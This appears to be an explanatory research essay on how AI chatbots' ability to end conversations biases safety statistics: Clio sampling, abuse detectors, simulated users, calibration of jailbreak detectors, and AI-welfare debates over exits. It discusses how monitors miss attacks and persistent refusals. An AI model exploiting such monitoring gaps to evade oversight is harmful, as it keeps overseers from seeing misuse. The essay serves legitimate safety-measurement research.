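*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to count behaviour without letting analysts read private chats. A Claude model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Software then groups answers with similar meanings, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. The system drops any group with too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes summaries that still contain private information.

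Analysts can then see each group's share of the sample. The meaning of that share depends on how Anthropic draws the sample.

Tamkin and colleagues used two sampling methods. For their figures on general use and on safety classifiers, they sampled conversations at random, so short and long ones were equally likely to be selected. To compare languages, they sampled the model's replies at random and kept one per conversation, which makes longer conversations more likely to be selected. In the invented example, sampling conversations gives 0.5% abusive both before and after the model starts ending conversations. Sampling replies gives about 1.0% before and 0.25% after. An analyst could describe either result as the share of conversations that are abusive.

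Because Clio drops groups below a minimum size, a fall in the number of sampled replies from abusive conversations can remove abuse from its results entirely. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how attackers could extract private information from Clio, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a group that is too small. Suppose the invented chatbot had much more traffic, in the same proportions, and Anthropic's method picked 10,000 replies from it. About 100 would come from abusive conversations before exits and 25 after. Clio would then drop the group, and an analyst would see no abuse. This doesn't apply to Anthropic's safety investigations, which switch off the minimum size and can trace results to individual accounts.

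Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't suited to studying rare behaviour and can't prove that something is absent. Their samples date from October and November 2024, before Claude could end conversations, and the published results cover only consumer chats on Claude.ai. A new run on the same service would include conversations that Claude had ended early, so a fall in some hostile category since 2024 could be an artefact of those endings.

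### Patterns that take several turns to recognise

Some behaviour is visible only over several messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety updates for cases in which risk emerges gradually, through subtle or evolving cues. Sustained cruelty is an even clearer example, because by definition it spans several messages. If the model ends a conversation early, there may be too few messages for a detector to recognise the pattern.

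Suppose a detector finds 90% of the example's abusive conversations at full length but only 40% of those that stop after five abusive messages. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary conversations, or about 10 each month. In the month before the model can end conversations, the detector flags 45 abusive conversations and 10 ordinary ones, or 0.55% of the total. In the month after, it flags 20 abusive conversations and 10 ordinary ones, or 0.30%, even though the true share of abusive conversations is 0.5% in both months.

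Analysts who know a detector's error rates often correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

With the error rates for full-length conversations, this gives the correct 0.5% for the first month but 0.22% for the second, because the detection rate is no longer 90%. The company can find the new rate by taking full-length conversations that people have already labelled, cutting them after five abusive messages, and running the detector again.

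Detectors can miss a lot even in full-length conversations. Anthropic's classifiers flagged 31% of a group of conversations that Clio labelled as unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. The classifiers also often flagged harmless requests for help with job applications, like the one that opens the invented conversation in the first section.

### Comparing categories and periods

Claude's rules forbid it from ending a conversation when someone may be at risk, so its logs don't allow a fair comparison of how common crises and abuse are. Suppose the invented service also has 50 conversations with users in crisis, each with 20 messages that show the crisis. The log would contain all 1,000 of those messages but only 250 abusive ones, so crises would look four times as common as abuse. Counting conversations instead of messages would fix this if the detectors were perfect, but at the detection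 rates above, they would find 45 crisis conversations and 20 abusive ones.

The definition of a crisis can add to the gap. On Claude.ai, an Anthropic classifier shows users a banner with sources of help when a conversation involves possible suicidal thoughts. It also responds to fiction centred on suicide, so a count of banners would include people writing such stories.

Changes to the exit rule cause a similar problem for comparisons over time. Claude got the tool for ending conversations in August 2025, partway through one of Anthropic's half-year reporting periods for bans. The new rule against cruelty to its models will apply to only the last 50 days of the July–December 2026 figures. If Anthropic bans some users under that rule, the total will rise even if no one behaves worse. The tool's arrival in Claude Code could also make earlier and later figures on programming sessions hard to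 compare.

Analysts can make two periods more comparable by shortening the older conversations. In the invented example, they would cut each old conversation after its fifth abusive message and count again, which gives 0.25% for both months. A real model doesn't leave at a fixed point, so they would need to run the model on the old conversations to see where it would have left, much as Ensign and colleagues did with WildChat.

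### Whether exits reduce abuse

Abuse might also actually fall. After being cut off once, a user may decide that insulting the model isn't worth the trouble, or may calm down before opening a new chat. Shorter logs and better behaviour both lower the number of abusive messages, so researchers can't separate the two effects by counting those messages.

In this extension of the invented example, the two explanations lead to the same message count.

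| Invented example | Exit after five messages, 20 users deterred | Exit after three messages, nobody deterred |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages | 150 (0.15%) | 150 (0.15%) |
| Abusive conversations | 30 (0.3%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| Users who send a first abusive message | 30 | 50 |

The last row is the most useful because a user's first abusive message comes before any exit for abuse, so shorter conversations don't explain a drop in the number of users who send one. The company still has to check what happened to the 20 missing users. If they now chat politely on the same accounts, deterrence is a good explanation. If they have stopped using the service, they may be abusing another chatbot, and if they have opened new accounts, they may still be sending abuse from those.

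The fall from 1.0% to 0.25% would disappear if each ended conversation had contained 15 more abusive messages, which is the tipping point as defined earlier. Old logs help here too. If they show that abusive users typically sent 20 messages before the tool existed, then 15 more is what we would expect, and there is no reason to infer a change in behaviour.

Other things change over the same months, including the model and the people who use it. A stronger test would enable the exit tool for a random half of users and compare how many users in each half send a first abusive message in later weeks. This would require a large service, because an exit can deter only people who have experienced one or heard about one, and Anthropic says most users never will.

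Publicity could also raise the measured rate of abuse for a while. Curious users probably tried to provoke exits when the tool was new, as the reporter for The Decoder did. Their messages would look like abuse in a log, so a decline after the novelty wore off could be mistaken for evidence that the tool deters abuse.

There is no published evidence on whether exits deter anyone. The resellers' networks show that some people keep going after a ban, but resellers have a financial incentive to. Someone who insults a chatbot out of boredom might give up much more easily.

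### Counting exits as a sign of abuse

The log also records when a model ends a conversation, and a developer might argue that this record is more useful than the messages that would have followed. It shows that the model assessed the whole conversation and found that it met a strict standard, which is more than most classifiers can provide.

This argument is strong for counts of conversations and users. In the invented example, the detector finds only 20 of the 50 shortened conversations, but all 50 contain an exit. Combining the two signals also works if the model leaves only some abusive conversations, because the rest run to full length and the detector finds most of them. If the model leaves half, the exits identify 25 conversations and the detector finds about 22 of the other 25. The total of about 47 is slightly more than the 45 the detector would find if the model never left.

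Exits alone would be a poor measure of abuse, since they depend on the model as much as on the user. In Mehta's test, counting exits would have given an estimate of zero for verbal abuse. If a company switched to a model that leaves more readily, it would appear to have more abusive users. The log also has to record why the model left, because it sometimes leaves at the user's request.

The combined count also assumes that the detector works as well on conversations the model stays in as on those it ends. That may be optimistic for Claude, because Anthropic's classifiers are also Claude models, and both could miss veiled or sarcastic cruelty. Anthropic could check by having people read a random sample of conversations that neither signal flagged, but because abuse is so rare, the sample would have to be large to find many cases.

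Recording that the model ended a conversation doesn't reveal how many more abusive messages the user would have sent. If the model ends the conversation after five insults, the log is the same whether the user would have sent one more or fifty.

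## Ways to recover what exits remove

Most of the corrections so far reuse data already in the log, but a developer can also collect new data, either from live conversations or by running models on stored ones. The method that needs the fewest assumptions is to continue real conversations after the model has tried to end them, which has obvious drawbacks. The alternatives have smaller drawbacks but depend more on assumptions or simulated users.

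### Record the exit and its probability

The easiest step is to record, for each exit, all the text the model received, the model version, the stated reason and the estimated probability of an exit at that point. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) similarly recommends that logs of agent tests include the agent's submission and the grader's input, rubric and decision.

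Exits also need their own category. Dubois and colleagues sort agents' behaviour into four types, the most severe of which is persistent refusal without attempting the task. An exit after several refusals would probably be counted as this type, along with conversations in which the user could still ask again. If testers report exits separately, readers can calculate the lowest and highest possible success rates, as in the invented red-team test.

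Logs should record warnings as well as exits. Ensign and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4's instructions for the exit tool required it to warn users explicitly before ending a conversation. Some users will stop writing after a warning, and if the log omits the warning, their departure will look ordinary. Suppose the model warns 100 hostile users, 30 of them stop, and it ends the other 70 conversations. An analyst who counts only exits would assume that those 30 users lost interest on their own.

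The exit probability is harder to get. Of the three ways to leave that Ensign and colleagues tested, only the inserted question lets researchers read the probability directly from the model's output. For a tool like Claude's, the developer needs the reruns described earlier, including for conversations that continued, because those receive the weights. Running 10,000 ten-turn conversations 50 times at each turn takes 5 million model calls, though skipping the turns before the first refusal would avoid many of those calls.

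Even perfect records don't solve the overlap problem where the model always exits.

### Decline a random share of exits

In 1946, the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a way to deal with people who don't answer a mailed survey: interview a random sample of them in person. The estimate for the whole population is then

share who answered × their average + share who didn't × average in the follow-up sample

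Because chance picks the sample, it represents everyone who didn't answer, whatever their reasons.

The system could override a random share of the model's attempts to end conversations and have it reply instead. In an invented example, a model tries to end 1,000 conversations. The system continues 100 of these, chosen at random, and 30 lead to a harmful reply. The estimated rate of harmful replies if all 1,000 had continued is therefore 30%, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, and a 95% interval of roughly 21% to 39%. Without the 100 continued conversations, the log would be consistent with any rate from 0% to 100%.

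| Exits declined (invented example) | Expected harmful replies | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.5 | 12% to 48% |
| 100 | 30 | 21% to 39% |
| 400 | 120 | 25.5% to 34.5% |

Halving the interval's width takes four times as many declined exits and produces four times as many harmful replies. The developer can limit the damage by screening each reply and ending the conversation at the first harmful one before the user sees it. This loses no information if the goal is to estimate whether a harmful reply would have occurred, but the screen will miss some harmful replies.

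Random declines also solve the overlap problem. If the system declines 10% of exits, no kind of conversation disappears completely, and no weight has to exceed 10. In the earlier example where the model always left severe conversations, about 10 of the 100 would remain instead of none. The system should make the random choice once per conversation. If it chose again each time the model tried to leave, only 1% of conversations would continue past two attempts.

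Implementation details can spoil the result. If the model's context shows a failed attempt to leave, its next reply may differ from one written without an exit tool. If the model warns the user that it will end the conversation and then continues, the user may conclude that the warnings are empty. Like the statistical corrections, declined exits can't undo any effect the tool had on earlier replies.

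### Continue the conversation with a simulated user

A developer can generate the first missing reply without a user. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes real conversations with identifying details removed, keeps each one unchanged up to some point, and generates the next reply with a model awaiting release. A developer could do the same with conversations that a model ended, with the exit tool switched off. Rerunning the same conversation a hundred times would show how often the model gives in at that turn.

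Continuing the conversation past that reply requires someone to play the user, and researchers usually use another language model. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) compared such models with the people they were imitating. Huang took WildChat conversations in which the chatbot had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and had each simulator write the user's next message. Another model then classified each real or simulated message by whether it pushed back.

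| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

The Claude rows come from only about 200 conversations. After a challenge, Sonnet and Opus increased their pushback about as much as real people did, but they pushed back far too often overall. GPT-6 Luna reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right. After challenges a judge considered correct, Luna pushed back 21% of the time, close to the 19% for real users. After those judged incorrect, which included many unwarranted refusals, Luna pushed back 49% of the time and real users 24%. If this carries over to ended chats, Luna would imitate users fairly well after a justified refusal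 but protest far too much after a mistaken one.

The simulators also never changed the subject, while real users did 6% to 10% of the time. Huang thinks the prompt probably caused this. Such a simulator would never produce the user from the first section who apologises and goes back to the job application.

People also give up, which simulators imitate badly. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Simulators that continued these conversations from a given point closely matched the customers who went on to buy. Among those who didn't, 25.1% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest cut its average error to a fifth of its previous level, but because it couldn't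 reliably identify who was about to leave, it then showed too little interest when playing customers who did buy.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who carried out 165 customer-service tasks. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulators were too cooperative and showed little frustration. This seems to conflict with Huang's results, where most simulators objected too much, so developers can't assume that simulators always err in the same direction. The human participants were also playing assigned roles. Chen argues that someone told to book a flight never really decides against it. Similarly, nobody in Zhou and colleagues' study had a reason of their own to be cruel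 to a chatbot.

Developers can make simulated users angrier. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), the chance that a simulated user expresses anger rises with each failure or delay. This method would simulate the frustrated programmer better than the user who is abusive from the start. The simulator may also refuse to write abuse. Hoffman et al. (2025), in *Promoting Online Safety by Simulating Unsafe Conversations with LLMs*, found that safety training made some unsafe conversations difficult to simulate.

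None of these studies covered conversations that a model had ended. The best check would be to compare simulated continuations with real ones from declined exits. A comparison with a hundred real continuations could show how far to trust thousands of simulated ones.

### Delete turns from old, complete logs

Before a chatbot gets an exit tool, its logs contain the turns that exits would later remove. A developer can use them to test a correction against a known answer:

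1. Run the model with the exit tool at each turn of the old conversations, and record where it would have left.
2. Delete everything after that point.
3. Apply each correction to what remains.
4. Compare the results with the answer from the complete logs.

Ensign and colleagues have already done the first step on real conversations by recording exits without enforcing them. In the earlier example of 200 conversations labelled "abusive", the test would show that weighting by the exit probability works but weighting by the label does not.

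Chen and colleagues ran a test of this kind on missing ratings. They started with 3,300 Chinese customer-service dialogues that human annotators had rated from 1 to 5. Language models playing customers with different personalities decided who would leave a rating, and the researchers hid the other ratings. The midpoint of the researchers' estimated range differed from the true average rating by 0.06 points on average, and its error was about 41% lower than the classical methods' error. The ratings varied little (69% were 4s), so methods could do worse on data with more extreme opinions.

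Running a new model on old conversations mostly takes computing time, but the developer also has to keep old logs that privacy rules may require it to delete. The replies in those logs come from a different model, which can change where the new model ends the conversation.

A more basic limit is that the deleted turns are missing at random by construction, so weighting by the exit probability will pass the test wherever enough similar conversations continue. The developer has good reason to drop a correction that fails, but one that passes may still fail on live data for reasons the test leaves out, such as users behaving differently once they know the chatbot can leave.

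### Detectors that need complete attacks

Some safety tools depend on complete conversations for their own settings. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, describe a detector that scores a conversation after each turn and ends it if the score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer needs n malicious conversations, with labels for the turn at which the chatbot first gives a harmful reply. For a target success rate γ, the method chooses the least strict threshold that satisfies

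conversations stopped in time ≥ (n + 1) × γ

The detector then stops a new attack in time with probability at least γ, if the new attack and the n old ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probabilities.

Suppose the target is 90% and the developer takes 100 attacks from logs, so the detector has to stop at least 91 in time at the chosen threshold. The chatbot ended 40 of the attacks before giving any harmful reply, and the other 60 all contain one. If the developer labels the 40 as harmless, they count as stopped in time at any threshold, because there was no harmful reply to stop. The detector then has to catch only 51 of the other 60, or 85%. In a product without an exit tool, some of the 40 attacks would have succeeded, and nobody knows how many of those the detector would catch.

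Dropping the 40 avoids counting automatic successes and raises the requirement to 55 of the remaining 60. But the guarantee then covers only attacks where the chatbot wouldn't have ended the conversation. Zhang and colleagues examined a similar mismatch by setting thresholds on some attack strategies and testing them on others. The detector still met its target in most but not all cases.

The detector creates the same problem for the next detector, because the attacks it stops have no later turns. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiring randomly chosen red teams to produce the calibration data. Those teams should attack a version of the model without the exit tool, while the detector records scores but doesn't end conversations.

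AI-written attacks are cheaper than human-written ones but may be too easy to catch. When set to stop 5% of harmless conversations, the detector missed 12.5% of attacks in one set with AI-written attacks and 47.2% in a set based on human red-teamers' prompts. The two sets also used different harmless conversations and different target models, so the attackers may not account for the whole gap.

### Use labels written by a model

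A language model can also label every conversation, including the ones with no rating. Earlier sections gave the results of Chen and colleagues' method, which uses such labels to narrow the worst-case bounds. They call the label a *weak shadow variable*. Their assumption is that it doesn't help predict whether a rating is missing once the analyst accounts for the true rating and other recorded characteristics:

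P(R = 1 | F, Y, X) = P(R = 1 | Y, X)

where F is the label, Y the true rating, X the other recorded characteristics, and R = 1 if the log contains the rating.

In an invented example, 100 of 200 conversations have a rating, and 40 of those are likes. A model labels each conversation "yes" or "no" according to whether the chatbot resolved the user's problem. In the rated conversations, it writes "yes" for 80% of the likes and 20% of the dislikes. In the unrated ones, it writes "yes" 32 times. If the label relates to the rating in the same way there, the number of missing likes, L, has to satisfy

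0.8 × L + 0.2 × (100 − L) = 32

so L is 20. The overall like rate is 60 out of 200, or 30%, instead of the 40% in the log. This is the same arithmetic that corrects a detector with known error rates.

When there are more possible ratings than label values, many mixes of missing ratings can fit the labels. Suppose ratings run from 1 to 3, and the label is "yes" for 10% of conversations rated 1, 20% of those rated 2 and 90% of those rated 3. Suppose also that 34% of the unrated conversations are labeled "yes". At one extreme, 70% of the missing ratings are 1s and 30% are 3s, for an average of 1.6. At the other, 80% are 2s and 20% are 3s, for an average of 2.2. The average missing rating must therefore lie between 1.6 and 2.2, whereas without the label it could be anywhere from 1 to 3. Chen and colleagues find the ends of this range with *linear programming*, a standard way to find the smallest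 and largest values of a sum under linear constraints. In their customer-service test, the labels cut the average width of the range from 2.05 points to 0.23, which is the 89% reduction mentioned earlier.

Labels from a neutral "service auditor" gave narrower ranges than labels from a model playing the customer, and yes-or-no questions about whether the problem was solved gave the narrowest. Including details about the customer's personality made labels more informative about the rating, but also more likely to predict whether the customer would leave one.

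The assumption is hard to defend for exits. Suppose the 100 unrated conversations in the like-or-dislike example all ended in exits, and the threats that led to those exits also made the labelling model less likely to write "yes". If the model wrote "yes" for only 10% of the missing dislikes, it would produce 24 "yes" labels instead of 32. The method would then estimate about 7 missing likes instead of 20, and an overall like rate of 23%.

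Chen and colleagues allow for such violations with a parameter ρ. Among conversations with the same rating, the odds of a missing rating for any one label may differ from the overall odds by a factor of up to e^ρ in either direction. At ρ = 0 the original assumption holds, and larger values widen the range. A ρ of 0.7 allows a factor of about 2, which would cover the example. An analyst can raise ρ until the conclusion changes, as in a tipping-point analysis.

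For most developers, the labels will be more useful for ratings that users chose not to leave, which reruns can't correct for. A developer could therefore use weighting to correct for exits and use labels for these missing ratings.

### If exits protect someone

Anthropic introduced exits in case its models have welfare. If they do, blocking exits in order to collect data may harm the models that exits are meant to protect.

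In *Claude, Consciousness, and Exit Rights*, philosopher Robert Long of Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies AI welfare, tentatively supports giving models a limited ability to leave conversations, although he doubts that Claude is conscious. Eleos looks for measures that make sense even if today's systems probably can't suffer, and prefers those that also serve other purposes, avoid high costs and risks, and keep options open as researchers learn more. By those criteria, losing safety data counts against exits, so an inexpensive way to recover it would strengthen the case for allowing them.

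Sceptics think the model probably has no welfare to protect. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* compares interviewing Claude about its preferences to a pastry chef asking a croissant whether it's flaky, because training shapes the answers. The newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective argues that if a chatbot feels no love when it writes "I love you", the words can only come from mirroring and amplifying the user's emotions. Apparent distress at abuse could have the same source. On this view, a declined exit does the model no harm, and the remaining objections concern the users who receive harmful replies.

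In *Claude's Right to Die?*, Goldstein and Lederman (2025) object to exits on welfare grounds, arguing that for an AI with welfare, ending the chat could be akin to unintended suicide. If so, declining an exit might be kinder.

Working offline doesn't avoid the conflict. Estimating exit probabilities with 200 reruns for each of 1,000 ended conversations means processing hostile text 200,000 times, while the random sample needed only 100 continued conversations. If processing abuse harms a model, the reruns could be much worse than the random sample. If being unable to leave harms it, reruns with the exit tool are acceptable, but simulated continuations without the tool are not. Nobody knows whether either of these things harms a model.

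Some designs should be acceptable to both sides. One is to keep better records of exits, which doesn't expose the model to more hostile messages. Another is to turn the exit tool on for a random half of users first when a developer extends it to another product. The model keeps every exit it already had, and the other half of users provide complete conversations for comparison because the model can't end them. Someone confident that models suffer would still object to the delay, but it could be short.

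A developer could also ask the model whether it is willing to continue. This would introduce a new selection bias, because the model would probably agree more often in milder conversations. The system can limit the problem by picking the random sample first and asking only in those conversations. Suppose the model agrees in 60 of 100, and 18 of those lead to a harmful reply. If it had continued in all 100, the rate of harmful replies would have been between 18% and 58%, before allowing for sampling error. That range is much wider than 21% to 39%, but the developer can get it without overriding any refusals.
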